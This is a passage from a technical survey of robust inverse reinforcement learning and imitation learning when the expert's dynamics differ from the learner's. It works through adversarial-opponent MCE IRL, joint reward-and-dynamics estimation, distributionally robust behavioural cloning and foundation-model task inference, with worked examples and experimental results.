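For a fixed $\theta$, the inner part is a robust reinforcement learning problem with reward $\theta_s$ in state $s$. The outer part adjusts the reward until the occupancies match. Viano and colleagues argue that the problem has a unique solution, but their argument considers one fixed member of the set at a time and relies on their faulty rank condition.

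The learner has only its own environment to practise in, so it cannot try out other dynamics directly. The way round this comes from a 2019 result by Chen Tessler, Yonathan Efroni and Shie Mannor. Suppose $\bar T$ may only produce outcomes that the learner's own actions could have caused. An opponent with policy $\pi_{op}$ picks an action in each state, so that $\bar T(s'\mid s)=\sum_b\pi_{op}(b\mid s)\,T^L(s'\mid s,b)$, whatever the learner does. Then

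$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\alpha T^L(s'\mid s,a)+(1-\alpha)\bar T(s'\mid s)\Big]=\sum_a\Big[\alpha\pi(a\mid s)+(1-\alpha)\pi_{op}(a\mid s)\Big]T^L(s'\mid s,a)$$

A learner can prepare for altered dynamics by letting an opponent take over some of its moves. Suppose that in the learner's own environment, each action comes from the learner with probability $\alpha$ and from the opponent with probability $1-\alpha$. The probabilities for the next state are then the same as if the learner acted alone in the altered environment, and so are the probabilities for whole sequences of states.

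This equality holds only for the restricted $\bar T$. The full set $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$ contains many other dynamics, so its worst case is at least as bad:

$$\max_\pi\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}_\alpha}\mathbb{E}[G\mid \pi,T]\ \le\ \max_\pi\min_{\pi_{op}}\mathbb{E}\big[G\mid \alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\pi_{op},\,T^L\big]$$

Here $G$ is the discounted sum of the rewards $\theta_s$ and the learner's entropy bonus. A policy that withstands the opponent may still fail under some members of $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$. For example, an opponent can steer the car towards the ditch but cannot put ice on the road. Viano and colleagues bound the gap between the two sides. Like the bound for soft-optimal experts, theirs grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, and it is too large to be useful in the examples here.

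The restriction also has an advantage. The harm an opponent can do depends on the agent's state, so the agent learns to avoid states where a single wrong move does a lot of harm. This would not help against the full set, where the worst case can do equal harm in every state.

### The game and the learning loop

The learner, now called the player, and the opponent form a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For a given reward, Viano and colleagues solve it by repeating two updates:

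$$Q(s,a,b)=\theta_s+\gamma\Big(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{T^L}[V(s')\mid s,a]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{T^L}[V(s')\mid s,b]\Big)$$

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\min_b Q(s,a,b)\Big)$$

where $a$ is the player's action and $b$ the opponent's. The player ends up with a soft-optimal policy that takes the opponent's moves into account. The opponent earns no entropy bonus and simply picks the most harmful action. Because $Q$ is a sum of a part that depends on $a$ and a part that depends on $b$, the opponent's best move does not depend on the player's. It is always the action with the lowest expected next value.

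The full algorithm starts with an initial reward $\theta$ and initial policies for the player and the opponent. In each round it computes the state occupancy of the mixed policy $\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\pi_{op}$ under $T^L$. It updates $\theta$ as ordinary MCE IRL does, but with the mixed policy in place of the learner's, and then solves the game again for the new reward. After the last round it returns the player's policy and discards the opponent's.

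The mixture of player and opponent has to match the expert, but only the player is deployed. The player therefore does not need to imitate the expert's accidents if the opponent's moves produce similar ones. Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the opponent and gives ordinary MCE IRL.

### The three-state example again

In the three-state example, the expert always chooses $a_1$ but slips into the bad state 10 percent of the time, while the learner's $a_1$ never slips. The opponent always picks $a_2$, which leads to the bad state. If $\alpha=0.9$ and the player chooses $a_1$ with probability $p$, the mixture reaches the good state with probability $0.9p$. The expert reached it with probability 0.9, so the occupancies match when $p=1$. The player then earns 9, the maximum in the learner's environment, while ordinary MCE IRL earns 7.2.

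For other values of $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 1, the player chooses $a_1$ with probability $0.9/\alpha$ and loses $18(\alpha-0.9)/\alpha$. If the opponent is half as strong as it should be ($\alpha=0.95$), the loss is 0.95, about half the original 1.8. An opponent that is too strong does no harm here, because when $\alpha$ is below 0.9 the mixture always reaches the good state less often than the expert did, so the algorithm keeps raising that state's reward and the player moves towards always choosing $a_1$.

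The learned reward improves as well. Ordinary MCE IRL greatly underestimates the difference in reward between the good and bad states. With the opponent at $\alpha=0.9$, the true reward makes the player choose $a_1$ with odds of about ten million to one, so it fits the recordings almost perfectly. The algorithm does not converge to the true reward, though. The learned difference keeps growing, because a soft-optimal player chooses an action with certainty only if the difference in reward is infinite.

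Viano and colleagues state that the loss vanishes whenever $\alpha=1-d/2$, which in this example is $1-\varepsilon$. In their proof, the opponent picks $a_2$ because it steers towards the state where the expert spent less time. That choice follows only if the expert slips less than half the time. Suppose instead that $\varepsilon=0.6$, so that $\alpha=0.4$, and that the algorithm starts with equal rewards and random policies for both sides. The mixture first reaches the good state half the time, more often than the expert's 40 percent, so the first update lowers that state's reward. The opponent now steers towards the good state, and since it makes 60 percent of the moves, the mixture keeps arriving there too often and every further update lowers the reward again. The player ends up always choosing $a_2$ and earns −9, while ordinary MCE IRL earns −1.8.

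An opponent also doesn't help when the expert has *fewer* accidents than the learner. In the earlier version with a safe alternative, the learner's $a_1$ reaches the good state only half the time, while the expert's always does. The expert's dynamics lie outside $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$ for every $\alpha$ above 0. The mixture never reaches the good state as often as the expert did, so the algorithm keeps making $a_1$ more attractive, and the player chooses it every time, as it does without an opponent.

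### The general guarantee is looser

Outside this example, the guarantee for robust MCE IRL is weaker than the one for the ordinary method. If the mixture matches the expert, the difference in return between the player's policy $\pi_{pl}$ and the policy $\pi_1$ learned without a mismatch satisfies

$$\left|V_L^{\pi_1}-V_L^{\pi_{pl}}\right|\ \le\ \frac{|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\gamma\,d+2(1-\alpha)\Big)$$

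The first term is the bound for ordinary MCE IRL and covers the mixture. The second covers the change from the mixture to the player alone, whose action probabilities differ from the mixture's by at most $2(1-\alpha)$ in total. The proof treats this change as a possible loss, although the method is meant to gain from removing the opponent. In the three-state example with $\alpha=0.9$, the bound rises from 18 to 38. That is too large to rule anything out, and the actual loss is 0.

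For the case where no policy can match the expert, Viano and colleagues derive a bound that can favour the robust method when the expert's dynamics are closer to the worst-case $\bar T$ than to $T^L$. They also compute the $\alpha$ that minimizes the bound, but the two published versions of the paper give different formulas for it. With $\gamma=0.9$, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and expert dynamics that are closer to the worst case by 0.1, the preprint gives $\alpha=0.975$ and the conference version gives about −7.5, which cannot be a probability. Both formulas also require the worst-case dynamics, which the user does not know before running the algorithm. The support for the method therefore comes from the example and the experiments.

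### Gridworld experiments

Viano and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and in Objectworld, a grid scattered with coloured objects. In the gridworlds, the reward of a cell is 0, −1 or −100, and the algorithm learns a separate reward for each cell. In Objectworld, a cell within three squares of a blue object has a reward of −2, or 0 if it is also within two squares of a green one. All other cells have a reward of −1. A neural network has to learn this rule from features of the grid, some of which are irrelevant to the reward.

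The expert's noise, the chance of a random jump, was 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2, and the learner's was 0, 0.05 or 0.1. They tried $\alpha$ values of 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, compared the policies with ordinary MCE IRL and with a policy trained on the true reward, and published the returns as plots. When the expert's noise was higher than the learner's, where ordinary MCE IRL does badly, the robust method stayed much closer to the policy trained on the true reward.

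The plots show one value of $\alpha$ for each environment and learner noise, the one that performed best:

| Environment | Learner noise 0 | Learner noise 0.05 | Learner noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld 1 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Gridworld 2 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Gridworld 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gridworld 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Gridworld with 3 features | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Objectworld | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

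The last gridworld describes each cell by only three features, two kinds of danger and a constant, to test the method when it cannot give each cell its own reward. The robust method clearly beat the ordinary one there too.

Viano and colleagues chose these values of $\alpha$ based on returns under the true reward, so the plots show how well the method can do with a good choice. IRL users do not have the true reward, so they should expect somewhat lower returns.

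The method did slightly worse than ordinary MCE IRL in some cases where the expert's noise was low, such as the first gridworld with learner noise of 0.05 or 0.1. Viano and colleagues attribute this to the conservatism of robust training. The shape of the uncertainty set suggests a more specific reason. If the expert's environment is less noisy than the learner's, the expert's recordings contain no extra accidents for the opponent to account for, so the opponent's moves only distort the match.

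The random jumps in these grids can take the agent to any cell, whereas an opponent can only move it to a neighbouring one. The opponent therefore cannot reproduce the expert's environment, even when $\alpha$ has the recommended value. The method still works, presumably because the mixture only has to spend about as much time in bad cells as the expert did, regardless of how it reaches them.

In a continuous version, GaussianGrid, the agent crosses a square from the upper left to the lower right and has to avoid a region of very low reward in the middle. With probability $\varepsilon$ the environment ignores its action and moves it 0.1 towards the middle. The agent's own largest step is about 0.07, so no opponent can reproduce a slip in one move. There are too many states to list, so Viano and colleagues replaced MCE IRL with relative entropy IRL, which estimates reward updates from sampled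 trajectories. They trained both players with policy gradients, which adjust each policy in small steps towards better returns. The robust version outperformed the standard one on average over five runs.

### Choosing the strength of the opponent

Ideally, the set should be the smallest that contains $T^E$. Viano and colleagues recommend $1-\alpha\approx d/2$, which in the grids is close to the difference between the expert's and the learner's noise levels. In the first gridworld, where the learner's noise is 0.05, the return begins to fall once the expert's noise exceeds 0.1 with $\alpha=0.95$ and 0.15 with $\alpha=0.9$, consistent with this recommendation. When both opponents are stronger than necessary, the weaker one ($\alpha=0.95$) gives the better return.

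The rule needs $d$, which depends on the unknown $T^E$. Viano and colleagues suggest first estimating the expert's dynamics from the recordings, with methods made for that purpose, and using the opponent to cover the estimate's errors. The estimate has to be accurate where the expert's and learner's dynamics differ most, because $d$ is the largest difference over all state-action pairs. If a heavy car behaves like a light one except when braking hard, then $d$ comes from hard braking alone, but an opponent chosen by the rule interferes just as often on straight roads. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues more generally that a set built on suitable prior knowledge keeps a robust policy from becoming too cautious. A single number $\alpha$ cannot encode such knowledge.

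### Training in a simulator that is slightly wrong

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification*, apply the same opponent to a problem that fits it better. An expert demonstrates on a real robot, the learner trains in an imperfect simulator, and the finished policy has to work on that same robot. A policy that works under every dynamics in a set also works under the real dynamics if the set contains them. In the earlier setting, the learner stayed in its own environment and needed the opponent only to interpret the demonstrations.

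The follow-up also narrows the uncertainty set to the dynamics that an opponent can produce, which turns the inequality between the robust problem and the game into an equality. However, the real dynamics must then belong to this smaller set, and occasional bad actions in the simulator usually can't exactly reproduce the effects of a heavier body or stiffer joints.

The algorithm extends generative adversarial imitation from observation (GAILfO), a version of GAIL whose discriminator takes pairs of consecutive states as input instead of states and actions. At each step, the simulator executes the player's action with probability $\alpha$ and the opponent's otherwise. The discriminator learns to distinguish the resulting transitions from the expert's, and its output rewards the player and penalizes the opponent. Like GAIL, the method returns a policy but not a reusable reward.

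Viano and colleagues tested it on five simulated robots: Half-Cheetah, Walker, Hopper, Swimmer and an inverted double pendulum. They set each simulated robot's mass to 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 or 2 times the real value, and varied joint friction by the same factors for the first three robots. The learner received ten demonstrations containing only states and trained for about 3 million steps. They compared plain GAILfO with training against seven different opponents, from $\alpha=0.999$, where the opponent makes one move in a thousand, to $\alpha=0.9$. The plots, which average three runs, show that policies trained with a suitable opponent transferred better to the real dynamics. These policies also performed better when the test environment had a mass or friction that neither the expert nor the learner had encountered.

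The best of the seven opponents beat plain GAILfO in 36 of the 40 combinations of robot and mismatch. The exceptions were Hopper with low friction and Swimmer with low mass, each at 0.5 and 0.75 times the real value. This count is weak evidence, because even if the opponent made no difference, the best of seven settings would beat a single baseline in 35 of 40 combinations on average. The evidence for the method is the size of the gains, which three runs per setting do not measure precisely.

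The best value of $\alpha$ also varies erratically. For Half-Cheetah with unchanged mass and friction, where the simulator was exact, it was 0.999 in the friction experiments and 0.98 in the mass experiments. For Hopper, it was 0.999 at twice the real mass and 0.97 at three quarters of the mass, although in theory a larger mismatch requires a stronger opponent. Viano and colleagues note that the best $\alpha$ also depends on details of training, such as how often each side updates its policy. To check for bias from picking the best setting afterwards, they repeated the continuous gridworld runs with new random seeds, and the gains held up. They did not repeat this check for the robots.

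They chose $\alpha$ by running each finished policy in the real environment. This takes far less real-world practice than training there, but each test in their experiments lasted 100,000 steps, which is a lot for a physical robot. They also suggest running one safe policy in both environments. Any difference in return gives a lower limit on the mismatch $d$. For example, with $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, a difference of 1.8 implies that $d$ is at least 0.02. This limit can rule out an opponent that is too weak, but it can't show that a given opponent is strong enough.

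### Later work

Few later papers combine IRL with a worst-case set of dynamics and return a reward. The 2022 follow-up returns a policy, as does *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026), which guards against a set of dynamics while learning only from recorded data. Villin and colleagues return a reward and prove that it transfers to new dynamics, but they allow for errors in the expert rather than in the dynamics. They show that if the expert is slightly mistaken about the goal, or acts more randomly than the learner assumes, the learned reward loses only about as much as the expert does. Viano and colleagues evaluated only the policy from their robust algorithm, so their experiments do not show whether the learned reward would work under a third set of dynamics.

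Some newer methods for robust reinforcement learning with a known reward could replace the opponent. Kim and Sreenath argue that training an opponent is often unstable and produces policies that are too cautious or robust only to a narrow range of disturbances. They instead use the set of all dynamics within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training dynamics. The worst case in this set reweights the probability of each next state $s'$ by $e^{-\eta V(s')}$, which makes bad outcomes more likely, and a single number $\eta$ controls how much. A small network predicts $\eta$ during training, so there is no second policy to train.

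This set has the opposite limitation to $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$. It can make an accident rarer or remove it, so it can include the dynamics of an expert who has fewer accidents than the learner. But it cannot add an outcome that never occurs in training, and if the training dynamics are deterministic, it contains only those dynamics. Kim and Sreenath therefore also train on a collection of simulators with different physical parameters, giving more weight to those in which the current policy does badly.

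## Robustness from recorded data, and estimating what the expert believed

The robust methods of Viano and colleagues require the learner to practise, either in its own environment or in a simulator. In *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025) name driving and surgery as settings where practice is unsafe or costly, so a learner may have only recorded data.

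The learner can use recorded data in two ways. Joint estimation infers both the reward and the dynamics the expert believed, and returns a reward the learner can reuse under $T^L$. Robust cloning copies the expert's actions and tries to make the resulting policy perform well under a range of dynamics around $T^E$. It returns only a policy.

### Fitting the reward and the dynamics together

Each recorded step holds two kinds of evidence. The action depends on what the expert wanted and on what it expected the action to do, while the next state depends only on the real dynamics. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, therefore treat the reward $r$, the believed dynamics $\hat T$ and the real dynamics $T^E$ as three separate unknowns. Their method, SERD, looks for the three that make the recordings most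 probable:

$$\max_{r,\,\hat T,\,T^E}\ \sum_{(s,a,s')}\Big[\log\pi(a\mid s;\,r,\hat T)+\log T^E(s'\mid s,a)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy of someone who has reward $r$ and believes in $\hat T$. SERD improves the estimates in small steps, so it has to compute how a small change in the reward or the belief would alter that policy. Differentiating the soft Bellman equation gives

$$\partial Q(s,a)=\partial r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\partial\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T,\,a'\sim\pi}\big[\partial Q(s',a')\big]$$

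The last term carries the effect of changes at later steps back to the current one. Herman and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge, because each round shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$. Each step of the fit requires solving for $V$ and then for these derivatives in every state, so SERD suits only small environments.

The advantage is that the expert's choices carry information about transitions nobody recorded. For example, if a walker always goes around a wood, and the rest of the walk shows what the walker likes, the detour is evidence that the wood is hard to cross.

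Herman and colleagues tested SERD on grids made from satellite images, where a move succeeds 80 percent of the time on open ground and only 30 percent in forest. SERD had to learn two reward weights and 45 transition parameters. It needed far fewer recordings than MCE IRL with dynamics estimated from counts, and it estimated the transitions more accurately. It also did better when they transferred the learned reward and dynamics to a second map with a new layout. The rules of motion were the same on both maps, so the test did not involve a dynamics mismatch. They also set the expert's believed dynamics equal to the real ones, so they did not test the case of a mistaken expert.

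In general the recordings cannot separate belief from reward. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for any alternative belief $\hat T'$, the reward

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(\hat T'(s'\mid s,a)-\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\big)V(s')$$

produces exactly the same policy. In the three-state example, an expert who knows that $a_1$ slips 10 percent of the time values it at 7.2. An expert who thinks it never slips, but dislikes performing $a_1$ by 1.8 points, also values it at $9-1.8=7.2$ and behaves identically.

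Making the reward depend only on the state does not remove the problem. If the good state's reward is $g$ higher than the bad state's and the expert believes the slip rate is $\varepsilon$, the odds of choosing $a_1$ over $a_2$ are $e^{9(1-\varepsilon)g}$. The choices determine only the product $(1-\varepsilon)g$, so an expert who expects more slips but has a larger $g$ can make the same choices as one who expects fewer.

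Economists also face this problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which infer preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust explain that these models arrive at the soft-optimal policy differently, by assuming that the decision maker always takes the best action but the analyst sees only part of the decision maker's situation, so the choices look random. If the unseen part adds extreme-value shocks to the rewards, the choice probabilities are the same $e^{Q-V}$ as in MCE IRL. The values $Q$ again depend on what people expect their actions to do, so an economist also has to assume or estimate beliefs before inferring preferences from choices.

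### A prior on how accurate the expert's model is

Wei and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by assuming that the expert understands its environment fairly well. They put a prior on the believed dynamics,

$$P(\hat T)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{(s,a,s')}\log\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the recorded transitions. A belief that makes the recorded outcomes likely gets a high prior probability, and $\lambda$ controls how much this matters. Combining the prior with the probability of the expert's actions gives the objective

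$$\max_{r,\,\hat T}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\Big[\log\pi(a\mid s;\,r,\hat T)+\lambda\log\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of recordings. At $\lambda=0$ the belief can be anything that explains the actions. Wei and colleagues compare SERD to this end of the scale, which is right for its general form. In Herman and colleagues' experiments, though, the believed and real dynamics were one and the same, and SERD's objective then equals this one with $\lambda=1$.

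A large $\lambda$ has a side effect that gives the method its robustness. The discounted log-probability of the expert's actions splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t]-\mathbb{E}_{T^E}[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t]\Big)\Big]$$

The outer expectations are taken over the recordings. The third part appears whenever maximum likelihood uses the wrong dynamics. If $\lambda$ is large, $\hat T$ agrees with $T^E$ wherever the expert went, so this part is close to zero. Maximizing the likelihood then means raising the first part, the reward the expert collected, and lowering the second, $V(s_0)$, which is the most any policy could earn under $\hat T$, entropy bonus included. Changing either the reward or the dynamics can lower $V(s_0)$, but the dynamics are free to change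 only where there are no recordings. As a result, unrecorded actions lead to low-value states in the estimated model.

For example, if a driver always takes the ring road, the fitted dynamics model can account for this by having the side street end in a ditch. The learner trains its policy inside that model, so it also learns to avoid the side street. Wei and colleagues point out that this is close to robust reinforcement learning. Here the uncertainty set is all dynamics that agree with the recordings.

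This protects the learner from the effects of not knowing $T^E$, which is a separate problem from a mismatch between $T^E$ and $T^L$. The model stays as close to $T^E$ as it can on the recorded transitions, so the method does not account for the learner having weaker brakes on the ring road itself.

#### The algorithms and their results

The full algorithm, BM-IRL, starts from a recorded state and simulates forward in $\hat T$ twice, once beginning with the expert's action and once with the learner's. It raises the reward along the first path and lowers it along the second. It also changes $\hat T$ so that the expert's action leads to more valuable states and the learner's to less valuable ones, while the prior keeps $\hat T$ close to the recorded transitions. A simpler version for large $\lambda$, RM-IRL, compares the learner's simulated path directly with the recording and changes $\hat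 T$ only to make the learner's actions lead to less valuable states.

Wei and colleagues also bound the gap in return between learner and expert. The part due to the model is

$$\frac{\gamma\,(C+1)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and the estimated dynamics on the expert's data, $R_{\max}$ limits the reward plus entropy bonus per step, and $C$, which is at least 1, limits how much more often the learner visits any state-action pair than the expert does. At $\gamma=0.99$, the value in their robot experiments, this exceeds the largest possible gap unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00005. The bound explains why an accurate model matters but guarantees little in practice.

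In a 5-by-5 grid, an expert walks from the lower left corner to the upper right, where the only reward is. The table gives the share of the estimated reward (expressed as a probability over cells) that falls on the goal alone, and on the goal and its two neighbours combined. The two-stage method fits the dynamics first and then keeps them fixed.

| Method | Goal cell | Goal and its two neighbours |
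|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two-stage | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| BM-IRL, $\lambda=0.001$ | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| BM-IRL, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| BM-IRL, $\lambda=10$ | 0.41 | 0.89 |

With the weak prior, the estimated dynamics also included diagonal moves that the grid does not allow, and these tended to point towards the goal. In this fit, optimism about the dynamics accounted for part of the expert's behaviour.

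The larger tests used the robots Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each learner received ten expert trajectories and a separate set of transitions of mixed quality for learning the dynamics. There were three such sets per robot, making nine settings. Wei and colleagues report that their algorithms beat behavioural cloning and three other offline methods in six settings and came very close to the best in two more. The algorithms clearly lost on Half-Cheetah with data from a partly trained agent's replay memory. That data covers little of what the expert does, and the researchers suspect that the adverse model was too conservative there. BM-IRL beat RM-IRL in seven of the nine settings but trained less stably, alternating between near-optimal and middling performance.

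All of these policies ran on the robots that produced the recordings, so the results are good evidence for learning from limited data but no evidence either way about changed physics. Wei and colleagues also did not retrain a policy on the learned reward under other dynamics.

### Robust behavioural cloning

Robust cloning skips the reward. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Behavioral Cloning for Robust Imitation Learning*, proposed the version that later work builds on, DRBC. It minimizes the worst-case copying error,

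$$\min_\pi\ \max_{T\in\mathcal T}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E^T}\big[\ell_\pi(s)\big]$$

where $\ell_\pi(s)$ is the difference between the learner's and the expert's actions in state $s$, and $\rho_E^T$ is the state occupancy that the expert's policy would have under dynamics $T$. The uncertainty set $\mathcal T$ contains all dynamics whose next-state distributions lie within a total variation distance $\kappa$ of $T^E$ at every state-action pair. Viano and colleagues centred their set on the learner's dynamics, because the learner could practise there. A learner with only recordings has samples from $T^E$, so the set has to sit around $T^E$ and one hopes that it reaches $T^L$.

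The learner cannot simulate any of these dynamics. But a change of at most $\kappa$ per step can shift the expert's state occupancy by at most $c=\gamma\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ in total variation distance, so it is enough to guard against every state distribution within $c$ of the recorded one. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* spells out the calculation for such a set. The worst distribution takes a fraction $c$ of the probability away from the states with the smallest error and puts it on the state with the largest. Its expected error is

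$$\min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[(\ell_\pi(s)-\nu)_+\big]+c\,\big(\max_s\ell_\pi(s)-\nu\big)_+ +\nu$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise, and the maximum runs over recorded states. Everything in the formula comes from the recordings. If a policy copies the expert perfectly in nine states out of ten and has an error of 1 in the tenth, its average error is 0.1. With $c=0.2$ the worst case is 0.3.

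The objective has two limits, whatever the radius. It can only reweight recorded states, so it ignores states that arise only under the new dynamics. Its ideal solution is also the expert's own policy, because a learner that copies the expert perfectly has zero error in every state and therefore zero worst-case error. A perfect clone of the light car's driver would still brake too late in the heavy car. The method guards against copying errors in states that were rare in the recordings but may become common when the physics changes. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* has a similar aim, but deals with shifts in the state distribution when the dynamics stay fixed.

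### Adding the balance equation

Agrawal and colleagues object that DRBC guards against state distributions that no dynamics could produce. The worst case might put most of its weight on a single instant in mid-stride, though no robot can spend most of its time there. Their method, BE-DROIL, requires the worst case to obey the conservation law for occupancies. In its usual form that law contains the unknown $T$, so they write it for triples of state, action and next state:

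$$\sum_{s'}\rho(s,a,s')=\pi_E(a\mid s)\Big[(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a}\rho(\tilde s,\tilde a,s)\Big]$$

The dynamics no longer appear in this equation because $\rho(s,a,s')$ already includes where each action led. The set contains every $\rho$ that satisfies the equation and lies within $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ of the recorded triples, measured by a smoothed version of total variation distance.

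To find the worst member, they attach a multiplier $Q(s,a)$ to each balance equation and a multiplier $\tau$ to the distance limit. The solution is a weight for each recorded triple:

$$w(s,a,s')=\max\Big(0,\ 1+\tanh^{-1}\frac{2e}{\tau}\Big),\qquad e=\ell_\pi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_E}[Q(s',a')]-Q(s,a)$$

$Q$ works like a value function in which the reward is the copying error. The quantity $e$ is positive when a step leads to more future error than $Q$ predicted, and such steps get a weight above 1. Training alternates between updating $Q$ and $\tau$ and updating the policy to reduce the weighted error. (The training objective in the 2025 paper prints the radius in one place where $\tau$ belongs.)

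Agrawal and colleagues cloned experts on four MuJoCo robots from between 2,000 and 8,000 recorded samples, then changed the physics and measured returns over 100 runs:

| Robot | What changed at test time | DRBC's radius |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Gravity, joint damping, thigh stiffness | 0.2 |
| Half-Cheetah | Back-joint stiffness, joint damping, friction | 0.3 |
| Walker | Gravity, actuator range, foot-joint damping | 0.5 |
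| Ant | Ankle and hip stiffness, actuator range | 0.6 |

The returns are published as plots. Ordinary cloning dropped sharply under these changes, DRBC declined more slowly, and BE-DROIL held up best on Hopper, Walker and Ant. On Half-Cheetah, BE-DROIL was best under changed stiffness but fell faster than DRBC under changed damping and friction. DRBC had a radius and learning rate tuned for each robot, while BE-DROIL used one configuration, tuned on Ant, for all four, which makes its wins on Hopper and Walker more convincing.

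### Robust task inference with a pretrained model

DRBC and BE-DROIL train a new policy for every task, which takes hours. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* moves the robust step to a *behaviour foundation model*, a network that learns a family of policies in advance from exploratory data without any reward. A vector $z$ of 50 numbers selects one policy $\pi_z$. Pretraining learns two functions, $F$ and $B$. For a reward $r$, $z$ is the average of $B(s)\,r(s)$ over the exploratory data, and the value of an action is approximately $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. To imitate an expert, one searches for the $z$ whose policy best matches the demonstrations, without changing the network.

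The paper replaces the ordinary matching error in this search with a worst-case error. RBFM-Light uses the ball of state distributions and the formula with the single extra number $\nu$. RBFM-Heavy uses the balance-equation set and its weights, with a small $Q$ network on top of the pretrained features. Both methods return a policy. Each $z$ corresponds to rewards in the pretrained model, but many rewards share the same $z$, and the paper neither extracts a reward nor tests one.

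The experiments covered twelve tasks on three simulated robots, with four expert trajectories per task. The changes at test time were large:

- **Walker:** up to 35 percent more gravity, twice the body mass, or 30 newton-metres of friction in each joint.
- **Quadruped:** gravity tilted by up to 37 degrees, softer ground, or a command range cut to as little as 30 percent.
- **Cheetah:** up to 30 percent weaker actuators, 25 newton-metres of joint friction, or joints that keep only 60 percent of their range.

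In most settings, RBFM-Heavy had the highest plotted returns, followed by RBFM-Light and then the ordinary search, and the gaps widened as the change in dynamics grew. On Cheetah with added friction, the ordinary search's return fell to almost zero at moderate friction levels, while RBFM-Heavy kept running. When the quadruped's command range became too small, every method failed.

The paper compares the methods with DRBC and BE-DROIL on Walker under added mass, where both RBFM versions stayed ahead throughout. Part of that lead may come from the set-up, because a behaviour foundation model also generated the expert trajectories, and a policy from such a family is easier for another one to copy. The difference in computing time is clearer:

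| Method | Time per task |
|---|---|
| DRBC | 5 h 23 min |
| BE-DROIL | 6 h 10 min |
| Ordinary search for $z$ | 1 min |
| RBFM-Light | 5 min |
| RBFM-Heavy | 10 min |

Pretraining adds about 14 hours, once for each robot. With 100,000 exploratory transitions for pretraining, the methods did not rank consistently, and the robust versions were consistently better only with a million.

The paper uses a radius of 0.8 everywhere, after trying values from 0.2 to 1.0 on one quadruped task with softened ground. With smaller radii, returns were higher on the original robot but fell more steeply on the altered one. In RBFM-Light, a radius of 0.8 puts four fifths of the weight on the worst state in each batch and spreads the rest over the worst fifth of the states, so the search mostly penalizes the largest copying errors.

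The radius guarantees robustness only to very small changes in the dynamics. With $\gamma=0.99$, an occupancy radius of 0.8 corresponds to a change of about 0.008 per step. These simulators are deterministic, so a robot with a different mass lands in a slightly different state after almost every action, and the total variation distance is then 1, its maximum. None of the altered robots is in the set of dynamics the theory assumes. The same is true of BE-DROIL's tests, so the evidence for both methods comes from their measured returns.

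A distance that accounts for how far the state moves would fit such changes better. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, guard against a Wasserstein ball around each state on the expert's path, which includes nearby unrecorded states. They extrapolate the expert's action in those states from the action and its derivatives at the recorded state. At run time, an adaptive controller also estimates disturbances and counteracts them. It needs a nominal model of the system, unlike DRBC and BE-DROIL.

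### When to model and when to hedge

| Method | What it returns | What it guards against | Tested under changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERD | Reward, believed and real dynamics | Errors in dynamics estimated from few recordings | No, only on a new map |
| BM-IRL, RM-IRL | Reward, dynamics model, policy | Adverse dynamics outside the recordings | No |
| DRBC | Policy | State distributions near the recorded one | Yes |
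| BE-DROIL | Policy | The same, if they obey the conservation law | Yes |
| RBFM | Policy, chosen by $z$ | As DRBC (Light) or BE-DROIL (Heavy) | Yes |

The choice depends mainly on whether the expert's actions are still right for the learner. In the three-state example they are, which is why a plain clone acts correctly. The same is roughly true for a robot whose joints have become a little stiffer. Hedging should work better in such cases, particularly if the learner doesn't know how its own dynamics differ from the expert's. A learned reward is of little use to a learner that has no model of $T^L$ to plan with.

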